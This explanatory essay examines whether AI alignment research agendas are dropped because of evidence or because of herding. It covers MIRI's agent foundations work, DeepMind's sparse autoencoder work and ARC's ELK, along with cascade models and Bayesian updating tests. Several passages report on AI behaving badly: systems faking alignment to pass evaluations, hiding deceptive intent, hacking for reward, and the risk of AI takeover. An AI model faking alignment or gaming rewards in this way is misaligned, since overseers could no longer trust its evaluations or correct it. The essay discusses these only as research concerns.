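# Research agenda turnover in AI alignment: learning from evidence or following fashion?

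## Research agendas in AI alignment and what it means for one to be dropped

AI alignment is research on building AI systems that do what people actually want. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. Alignment alone would not make AI beneficial, because an aligned system could still serve a harmful owner. Much of the work concerns future systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people across a range of domains, and systems that would surpass people altogether.

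Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and it turned to alignment around 2003, as MIRI recounts in its 2024 strategy update. Its early name for the subject was "the Friendly AI problem". The kind of work that dominates the field has changed several times since about 2013. Mathematical theories of ideal reasoning gave way to experiments on large neural networks, and one method for reading those networks' internal states quickly became popular, then lost some of its strongest backers. Researchers usually gave reasons when they changed agendas, but it is harder to establish whether those reasons were why they changed.

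### Why success is hard to observe

In physics, a failed prediction can settle a dispute. Classical mechanics gave the wrong answers about black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect, and quantum mechanics replaced it at small scales. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* uses this example to show that alignment lacks such tests. Researchers have no AGI system on which to try a method, and they might have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

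Most results are therefore about stand-ins, such as weaker models, artificial test cases or mathematical idealisations. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), researchers can reliably test their methods only on models below human level. Misbehaviour in such models is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) or act in obviously deceptive ways. A method that works on these models may fail on a system that does neither.

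More testing alone does not close the gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relays a proof that a finite set of observations cannot, in general, certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and according to the paper, narrow problems such as restricting an agent to approved actions may be solvable. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work, gives a more practical reason in *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 post on taking charge of it again. An AI whose only aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, so a clean test record would not distinguish it from a safe system.

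Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from current systems. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a range of views, from the view that success below AGI level carries straight over to AGI to the view that it gives no information about AGI at all. Since that essay appeared, current systems have become more like the ones researchers are worried about. Christiano thinks that his 2016 sketch of future AI describes 2026 well, and that there is no conceptually new step between a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over a government. He still puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. Researchers can now observe the relevant kind of failure, but they have no proof that a remedy will hold in stronger systems. They therefore have to choose what to work on with thin evidence,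 which leaves a good deal of room for reputation, funding and the example of colleagues to influence them.

### Agendas and turnover

A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that several researchers pursue together, with a stated argument for how the work would lead to safer AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. They argue that people who understood those computations could notice deception that isn't visible in the model's outward behaviour.

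It is often unclear where one agenda ends and another begins. *Methodology*, which describes how a group of reviewers compiled a survey of technical AI safety for the year to November 2025, says an agenda can be united by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The survey's roughly 70 agendas range from the tightly coherent Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", which the reviewers call enormous and leaderless. The reviewers split and merged many entries while compiling the survey, and they warn that the taxonomy is specific to its year. Some agendas will therefore seem to appear or disappear only because someone classified the work differently.

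Agenda turnover is the rise of some agendas and the decline of others, measured by people, papers, funding and attention. These measures need not move together, and the field's growth distorts all of them. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, an agenda with a constant number of researchers loses about half its share of the field in four years. The effect is larger for publication counts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the total number of papers almost tripled. Safety papers therefore rose from roughly 35 to 1,300. An agenda's share of safety research could shrink over that period even as it produced many times more papers.

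### Four things that "dropped" can mean

People say the field has "dropped" an agenda in at least four situations, and only one of them involves showing that the agenda was wrong.

The strongest reason to drop an agenda is refutation, where evidence or argument overturns an assumption on which the agenda rests. MIRI dropped its first plan for this reason. Its founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality, but Yudkowsky came to think he had been completely wrong. Clear cases are hard to find within alignment itself. *Disagreements about Alignment* points to Stuart Armstrong's "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever", which challenged a key assumption of ambitious value learning, the attempt to have an AI infer human values in full. But the essay says only that the assumption might be incorrect.

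Deprioritisation is a much weaker step, an announced decision to put less effort into an agenda without declaring it false or useless. A clear example is research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) reported that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had two main goals, to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them. Eleven months later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment", after SAEs had done worse than a simpler method on a practical task. They speculated that the field had over-invested, but they also wrote that SAEs were not useless, that future work on them would be valuable,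 and that they could imagine coming back. Summarising this as "DeepMind showed that SAEs do not work" would misreport a decision about staff time as a finding.

A name can also disappear while the work continues. People began to call "Friendly AI" alignment, though nobody had refuted it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true even where people cannot check, is harder to classify. In an overview of its research, ARC says it no longer pursues most of the many approaches covered in its original ELK report. Yet its home page presents its work on mechanistic explanations of neural networks as the most promising approach to the broader agenda in that report. A count of papers with "ELK" in the title would miss that ARC is pursuing the same aim with different methods.

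Finally, an agenda may stop attracting newcomers while its founders keep working on it. Christiano took up ARC's agenda again in 2026 while complaining that the safety community undervalues this type of work. An agenda can be "dropped" in more than one sense at once, and this case overlaps with the renaming of ELK.

Sponsors can also drop an agenda while its researchers continue it. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what ideal reasoning, choice and goal-directedness are for an agent inside its world. MIRI's agent foundations team left in June 2024 to continue the work independently. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had become pessimistic about the work yielding significant results in time. MIRI still praised the team's output, and a MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

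A lack of publications is weak evidence that an agenda has been dropped. *Methodology* lists agendas known to be inactive in a "Graveyard", and separately lists groups that are still active but published nothing that year. In most cases the reviewers asked the people concerned.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, and this distinction makes sense of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* lists him with Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos as one of three major historicists, philosophers who study scientific rationality through the history of science. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) contrasts acceptance with pursuit. Accepting an idea means treating it as true, and the question is how well the evidence supports it. Pursuing an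 idea means spending effort on developing and testing it, which a researcher can do without believing it, and the question is whether that effort is worthwhile.

Someone who has lost their keys might think the keys are probably at the office, an hour away, but search their coat first because that takes ten seconds. They are pursuing the theory that the keys are in the coat without accepting it. If a taxi then arrives and they stop searching halfway through the pockets, they haven't changed their mind about where the keys are.

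Many chemists did the same for much of the nineteenth century, working with John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it (Whitt, 1990, *Theory Pursuit*). Edward Frankland would not "accept it as true" but intended to keep using it "as a useful ladder". Jacobus van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory unfavourably, comparing it to an investment that barely paid the going interest rate of 4%.

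Duerr and Fischer take the investment comparison seriously. On their account, the expected gain from a project depends on how valuable its possible outcomes are and how likely the project is to reach them, and researchers weigh that gain against the cost. They do not think such judgements usually reduce to a calculation, but a crude formula helps to show what is involved:

worth of pursuing = *p* × *V* − *C*

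Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost. Effort can fall because *p* falls, because *V* falls, because *C* rises, or because another project now offers more. Only a fall in *p* reflects a lower opinion of the agenda's chances, and even then the cause may be a shorter deadline rather than a flaw in the ideas. MIRI gave a shorter deadline as its reason for withdrawing from agent foundations. Its wider move into policy had two causes. Stewart (2024) wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development.

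Working hard on an agenda also doesn't mean that researchers expect it to succeed. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He estimates that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers that an exceptional opportunity because few other projects offer as much.

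Acceptance and pursuit are still connected. Duerr and Fischer note that early empirical success is a legitimate reason to pursue an idea further, and by the same logic a run of failures is a reason to stop. A fall in effort is therefore some evidence of what researchers believe, though how much depends on why the effort fell.

### Results, colleagues or a shared event

Researchers may drop an agenda through evidence-driven updating, changing their beliefs, and then their effort, in proportion to what new results show. They may also be herding, which means choosing a direction because others have chosen it and giving those choices more weight than they deserve as evidence of its merit. Or a common shock may move many researchers at once, without any of them copying another. All three can produce the same curve of papers per year.

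The arrival of capable chatbots is the obvious candidate for a common shock. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the underlying models, GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic. Such an event is also evidence about how soon dangerous systems might arrive, though perhaps not about whether a particular alignment method works.

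Real decisions mix these causes. Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited negative results from several parallel projects. Taking other people's experiments into account is learning from evidence, not herding. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one of those projects, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both pieces of work, so the two verdicts are not fully independent.

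An employer can also end an agenda for reasons unrelated to its merit. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Why researchers leave an agenda matters to anyone who treats their departure as evidence, such as a student picking a topic, a funder, or a policymaker asking which safety methods to rely on. Suppose ten teams leave an agenda. If each ran its own test and was disappointed, there are ten tests to learn from, but if one team ran a test and the other nine followed it, there is only one. If a new model alarmed all ten, their leaving may be better evidence about that model than about the agenda. People who misread the cause may abandon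 a sound approach or keep funding a broken one, and a field that works on stand-ins has few ways to discover the mistake quickly.

The main episodes since 2013 are these.

| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | MIRI makes agent foundations a main focus | MIRI |
| 2016 | Christiano writes "Prosaic AI Alignment", on aligning AI built by scaling known methods | *Returning to ARC* |
| 2017 | MIRI shifts its main effort to engineering-heavy alignment research | MIRI |
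| December 2020 | Soares writes that the 2017 research push has "largely failed" | MIRI |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge | ARC |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | MIRI |
| 2023 | MIRI shifts its strategy towards policy and communications | MIRI |
| April 2024 | DeepMind's interpretability team names SAE work as its two main goals | Nanda |
| May 2024 | The heads of OpenAI's superalignment team resign | Fortune |
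| June 2024 | The Agent Foundations team leaves MIRI | MIRI |
| March 2025 | DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritises fundamental SAE research | Smith and colleagues |
| 2026 | Christiano returns to lead ARC | *Returning to ARC* |

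## How to tell learning from herding

When many researchers leave an agenda, outsiders can't easily tell how many of them judged it independently. Economists began studying this problem in the early 1990s, mostly in investors and consumers, but they noticed that it applied to researchers too. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentions academics who choose a topic because it is "hot", and Devenow and Welch (1996) list "what research to work on" among the simple decisions in which people herd. The economists' models explain how sensible people can all make the same mistake, and they suggest what to look for when a field changes direction.

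### Information cascades

An information cascade is a sequence of choices in which each person rationally copies predecessors and ignores private evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the standard model. Applied to research, the model has researchers decide one after another whether to take up a new method, which is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each has privately run a small pilot experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not those researchers' pilot results. Anyone indifferent between taking up the method and passing on it flips a coin.

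Ana goes first and relies on her pilot's result because she has no other evidence. Suppose the pilot succeeded and she takes up the method. Ben can infer her result from her choice. If his own pilot succeeded, he joins her. If it failed, the two results cancel and he flips a coin. Suppose he joins her.

Carla now knows that Ana's pilot succeeded and that Ben's probably did. Even if her own pilot failed, she should put the chance that the method is worthwhile at about 57%, so she adopts it. She would also have adopted it if her pilot had succeeded, so David learns nothing about her pilot from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

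The same thing can happen in the wrong direction. Suppose the method really is worthwhile. Ana and Ben both turn it down if Ana's pilot fails and Ben's either fails too or succeeds and he loses the coin flip:

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

They both take it up with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases, they split, their pilot results cancel out, and the next two researchers start over. The chance that the field settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. Cascades also start quickly, with less than a 0.1% chance that none has begun after ten researchers.

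A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps only slightly. Pooling a hundred pilots and going with the majority would almost eliminate the error. The same formula gives the comparison for weaker and stronger evidence.

| Accuracy of each pilot | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | The majority of 100 pooled pilots is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
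| 55% | 45% | 43% | about 16% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | practically never |

In Banerjee's starker example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, general opinion breaks the tie, and all hundred eat at A.

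Each person in these examples gives earlier choices the weight they deserve, so a cascade is not herding in the strict sense of giving them too much weight. It still harms the people who come later, because they never learn what Carla's pilot showed. This is one reason a field may benefit from keeping its researchers diverse.

The order of choices also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person chooses first, the second person defers and the cascade begins immediately. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second person would then still use their own evidence. In alignment, a large company's team with privileged access to models could easily be both the first to choose and the best informed.

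The model fits alignment only in part. Alignment researchers publish a great deal and usually explain their choices, and if everyone could see everyone else's pilots, a long enough run of contrary results would change the field's direction. But failed pilots often go unpublished, and *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) points out that a cascade can form even when all the information is public, if people judge its quality privately. Researchers may all read the same experiment on a small model and still have to judge for themselves whether its result applies to a much stronger one.

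Financial markets have a partial safeguard against herding that research lacks. In the simplest market model, each purchase raises the price until a buyer with bad private news no longer finds the asset worth buying, so people act on their own information again. The nearest equivalent in research is crowding, since a popular agenda leaves newcomers fewer easy problems and less credit. Crowding is only a weak deterrent if employers and funders are also expanding that agenda.

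### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on very little evidence, even though its size makes it look impressive. In the example above, an observer who sees a cascade in favour of the method should be about 75% confident that the method is worthwhile. This is true whether three people have joined or three thousand, because nobody after Ben has added any information.

One modest public result can therefore end the herding. Suppose someone publishes a test of the method that is right only 65% of the time, making it less accurate than a single pilot, and the method fails. Confidence in the method drops from 75% to about 62%. A researcher whose own pilot also failed is now only 41% confident and stays away, while one whose pilot succeeded still joins. Researchers are using their own evidence again, so if most of their pilots failed, the crowd will soon shrink.

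Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a possible case of herding among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid corn seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. This was a good reason to stop, and they had learned it from growing and eating the corn. A boom followed by a collapse therefore doesn't prove that people were following fashion, even if copying contributed to the boom.

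### Reputation, jobs and funding

People may also copy others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes do this even when it means ignoring valuable private information. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain why with an example of two investment managers. Neither knows whether she is skilled, and neither does her employer. Skilled managers see the same informative signal, while unskilled managers see unrelated noise. If the second manager copies the first and both lose money, the employer can conclude that both were skilled but unlucky. If she invests differently and loses money alone, she looks incompetent. She therefore copies the first manager, even when her own information favors a different choice.

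In the original model, copying for reputation depends on skilled managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that the second manager may copy even if skilled managers' errors are unrelated, except in special cases, such as when success and failure start out exactly equally likely. They also show that copying for information and copying for reputation can each occur without the other. So a good intellectual reason to defer to a leading lab does not rule out a career motive.

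A junior alignment researcher could face the same incentives as the second manager. If her agenda fails, she is less likely to be blamed if everyone else was working on it too than if she chose it alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe how investors whose pay depends on matching a benchmark shift their portfolios towards it more than its information value would justify. A researcher who competes for posts and grants against people on the fashionable agenda has a similar reason to move closer to it.

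Some shared incentives are legitimate. Banerjee distinguishes his cascades from cases where an activity becomes more worthwhile because other people are doing related things. An agenda with many researchers has working software, knowledgeable reviewers and colleagues to ask for help, which make it easier to join. When people leave, the work becomes harder, so a researcher can reasonably leave because others have, without thinking any less of the ideas.

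Conformity also comes from penalties and payoffs. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, this kind becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile however large it grows. If an agenda keeps its researchers through several public failures, jobs and funding are a more likely explanation than a cascade. An agenda that loses nearly all its researchers after one modest failure fits a cascade better, although funding can also disappear quickly.

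### How a rational person's beliefs move

Another approach is to ask whether the changes of mind themselves look reasonable, by comparing them with those of a Bayesian, an idealised reasoner who revises probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. People often summarise one property of a Bayesian's beliefs as "you should not be able to predict the direction of your next update". If you expect to be less confident next month, you already have a reason to be less confident today.

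Strictly, the rule concerns the average change. Someone who is 95% sure that a bridge is sound can expect tomorrow's inspection to go well and make them slightly surer. The small chance that it goes badly and makes them much less sure balances this out.

Suppose a researcher is about to test a method that she thinks has a 40% chance of working. She would raise her estimate to 70% if it passes and lower it to 20% if it fails. These plans are consistent only if she also thinks the method has a 40% chance of passing the test, because 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If she were sure it would fail, her estimate should already be 20%. By the same reasoning, someone who knows that each new model release will make them more pessimistic on balance should already be more pessimistic.

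Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this property into a statistical test. They compare two quantities for a belief that moves over time, where *π* is the probability a person assigns to a claim:

movement = the sum of (new *π* − old *π*)² over all the steps

uncertainty = *π* × (1 − *π*)

Uncertainty about a claim is greatest when someone gives it a 50% probability and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who change their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

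The proof starts with a single step, in which a belief goes from *a* to *b*. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is then (2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*). The first factor is fixed before the news arrives. The second averages zero, because a Bayesian's next belief is on average equal to the present one. The product therefore averages zero, and so does the sum over many steps.

For the researcher with the 40% belief, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Her uncertainty starts at 0.24 and falls to 0.21 if the method passes or 0.16 if it fails, for an expected value of 0.18. The expected reduction in uncertainty is therefore also 0.06.

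Someone caught up in a wave of enthusiasm might go from 20% confidence in an agenda to 70% and then down to 15%. Their movement is 0.5² + 0.55², or about 0.55. Their uncertainty falls only from 0.16 to about 0.13, so the movement is about 17 times the reduction.

This can still be rational, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose the first piece of evidence could move the person's belief to either 70% or 0%, and the second could move it from 70% to either 100% or 15%. A perfect Bayesian would then go from 20% to 70% to 15% about one time in ten. Augenblick and Rabin give a general limit for questions that eventually get an answer. For a belief that starts at 20%, their formula implies that a single path is suspicious at the usual 5% level only if total movement exceeds about 2.2.

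A large collection of such paths would be better evidence of irrationality than a single path, because the lucky and unlucky cases should balance. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than uncertainty fell. But the paths have to be reasonably independent. If fifty alignment researchers read the same two papers and all went from 20% to 70% to 15%, they would provide little more evidence of irrationality than one researcher would. A good test would follow the same people's beliefs on many unrelated questions.

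Even then, the test detects erratic updating, not copying. Someone who overreacts to papers they read alone can fail it without copying anyone. Carla and David would pass it, because everyone in an information cascade updates by Bayes' rule. The test also requires stated probabilities, which alignment researchers seldom publish regularly. Counting the researchers working on each agenda is a poor substitute, because when two agendas look almost equally promising, a tiny change of belief can justify moving all of one's effort from one to the other.

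### Common shocks

A common shock is the hardest alternative to rule out. Bikhchandani and Sharma call its effect "spurious herding". If interest rates suddenly rise, many investors sell shares at the same time, and each would have sold without knowing what the others were doing. They warn that distinguishing spurious herding from deliberate imitation is difficult and may be impossible.

They suggest accounting for public information first, then checking whether people still move together. In alignment, this would mean asking what else a shock should have changed. If researchers concluded from a new model that slow theoretical work could no longer finish in time, interest should fall in all such work, including agendas that no prominent person has left. It should also fall at roughly the same time among researchers who have little contact with one another. Exits that spread from one well-known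 group to its friends and former colleagues look more like copying.

Agreement alone does little to distinguish learning from herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which investors don't know how well informed the others are. Investors act alike in a well-informed market because most have seen the same accurate evidence, but they also act alike in a badly informed one, where they wrongly assume that the others know something.

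### Six signs of learning

The models suggest six signs of learning to look for when people abandon an agenda. Copying or a common shock can also produce each sign, and each can be absent even when people have learned something.

1. *Exits follow results and not announcements.* Researchers who leave soon after a negative result, before any leading group has withdrawn, can't be copying that group's withdrawal. If the result has been public for a year and they leave in the week after a famous lab does, copying is more plausible. In practice, results and announcements often come out together, as they did when DeepMind's team deprioritised SAE research. An announcement from a well-informed team is also evidence in itself, since the team may know of failures it hasn't published. Researchers with a grant to finish may leave late even though the original result convinced them immediately. A new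 model released in the same month could explain exits that seem to follow a result.

2. *The size of the move fits the strength of the result.* A small experiment on one model shouldn't empty an agenda. But people misjudge evidence without any help from a crowd. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A large reaction to a weak result could also be a cascade breaking, in which case the earlier enthusiasm was the mistake. Or the result may have coincided with a common shock that did most of the work.

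3. *People say in advance what would change their minds.* A researcher who writes that she will stop if a method fails to beat a simpler one, and then stops when it fails, has made it hard to argue that she invented the reason afterwards. She might still have picked a test she already expected the method to fail, or borrowed the test from colleagues who had turned against the agenda. The absence of such a statement means less, because few researchers make one and nobody can list every surprise beforehand. A new model with unexpected abilities may rightly change the minds of people who never thought to mention it.

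4. *Independent groups reach the result separately.* Negative results count for most when the teams behind them used different models, data and methods. Shared authors reduce that independence, as in the SAE studies of 2025, and so do shared datasets, which can give every team the same misleading answer. Publication can distort the count as well: once opinion has turned, negative results that people had left in a drawer become easier to publish. A common shock may also prompt many groups to run the same test in the same month, and their timing then looks like copying even if each did its own work.

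5. *Some well-informed people stay and say why.* Evidence in alignment is rarely decisive, so researchers with different starting beliefs should react differently to it. If everyone leaves at once and nobody defends the agenda, they may be watching one another more closely than the results. The innocent explanation is that the evidence really was decisive, or that a shock removed everyone's reason to continue. People who stay are not always weighing evidence either. They may have skills that are useless elsewhere, or an employer who pays them to continue. Their stated reasons help here, especially if they give numbers, as Christiano does for ARC's agenda.

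6. *The same evidence was not already available and ignored.* If critics made an objection three years ago and nobody moved, the objection alone cannot explain why everyone left this year. It may have needed company, however. A researcher who starts at 80% and sees three failed tests, each 70% reliable, should go to 63%, then 42%, then 24%. If she leaves once she falls below 50%, she leaves after the second failure, although it was no stronger than the first. A common shock can also make old evidence matter more. The complaint that an agenda would take twenty years is a minor one to somebody who expects to have thirty, and a good reason to leave once a new model persuades them that they have five.

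## Agent foundations, 2013 to 2024

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations without announcing that the ideas were wrong. A common account is that prosaic alignment, which starts from existing machine-learning methods, displaced this mathematical work.

### Why MIRI started with theory

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended their strategy to Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a project about to finish building AGI. He said the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, where engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about how the system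 will behave.

MIRI did not assume that machine learning would fail. Muehlhauser already thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he didn't think a safety-minded engineer would take it. Steinhardt answered that developers could add safety later if researchers did more technical work on it, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for that work. Amodei was sceptical that a system would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision module whose workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and was content to put a well-understood statistical learner inside a safe AI as long as it didn't control how the AI modified itself.

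Soares and Fallenstein set out the research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argued that testing could not establish that a very capable system was safe. Their example was a search algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that option.

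Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess in 1950. Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but without the idea of it, a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought a similar understanding of general intelligence would help whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred.

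### The Löbian obstacle

An AI may one day build a smarter successor or rewrite its own code, and it would need a reason to trust the result. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

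If both use the same system of logic, the agent must show that its own system can be relied on. Write □P for "the system can prove P". For any claim P, such as "this plan is safe", the agent needs to prove:

□P → P

Löb's theorem (1955) makes this guarantee useless. If the system can prove □P → P, it can also prove P, whether or not the plan is safe. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence S: "If the system can prove S, then P."

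1. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it can prove S. Combining the two, it can prove P.
2. By the guarantee, anything it can prove is true. So if the system can prove S, then P.
3. Step 2 is exactly the sentence S, so the system has now proved S.
4. From steps 2 and 3, the system concludes P.

An agent with this guarantee for every claim could "prove" that every plan was safe, including disastrous ones. An agent without it could still vouch for a successor that used a weaker logic, but that successor could vouch only for one with an even weaker logic, so an AI that rewrote itself many times would keep losing reasoning power.

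Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem through "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop, several years before he made the case for prosaic alignment. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that much of the obstacle carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability, though they acknowledged that it might look like an artefact of formal logic, since a real AI would rely more on probabilities than on proofs.

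### Logical induction

Probability theory deals well with ignorance about the world, but badly with ignorance about what follows from things one already knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 10%.

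*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a claim a 30% probability must buy or sell its share at 30 cents. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while the possible losses stay limited. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also gives the definition of exploitation in compact form.

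Suppose a reasoner always prices shares in claims that a particular digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader sells one share, waits for somebody to calculate the digit, and then sells another. Each sale brings in 30 cents and costs 10 cents on average, so the trader's profits grow indefinitely. The reasoner can meet the criterion only if the price settles near 10 cents. Or suppose two claims cannot both be true, but the reasoner repeatedly prices them at 70 and 60 cents. A trader who sells both collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1. To stop losing money this way, the reasoner has to notice that the claims conflict, even before proving or disproving either.

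The criterion allows traders to win a limited amount, because any reasoner with finite time will make some mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets it and proved that the algorithm has many other good properties. For example, it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. They also called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

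*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Logical induction succeeded by that standard, because it gave MIRI a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. A few years earlier, nobody there could write down any such theory. MIRI did not expect engineers to use the algorithm, and it brought nobody much closer to building a safe AI.

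### What "Embedded Agency" left unsolved

MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the remaining problems in a 2018 series of posts, which MIRI announced in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same material and able to alter herself. Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei, but any real AI would be in Emmy's position.

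| Area | Why it is hard for Emmy | Some of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | She takes only one action, so it is unclear what "would have happened" if she had taken another | Reasoning about an action she can prove she won't take; dealing with copies of herself |
| Embedded world-models | She can't hold a complete description of a world that contains her | Combining logic with probability; finding that her goals use concepts that don't fit reality |
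| Robust delegation | She must pass on her goals to a successor smarter than she is | The Löbian obstacle; learning the goals of a less intelligent creator; accepting correction |
| Subsystem alignment | Parts of her may develop aims of their own | Searching for good solutions without accidentally creating a hostile optimiser |

The combination of logic and probability was still on the list two years after logical induction, which had solved only part of it.

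Löb's theorem causes trouble even in trivial choices. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent proved P, it would take the $5 and get $5. The second half of P would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part is always true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P. Given enough time to search, it finds this proof and takes the $5.

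### The unpublished programme, 2017 to 2020

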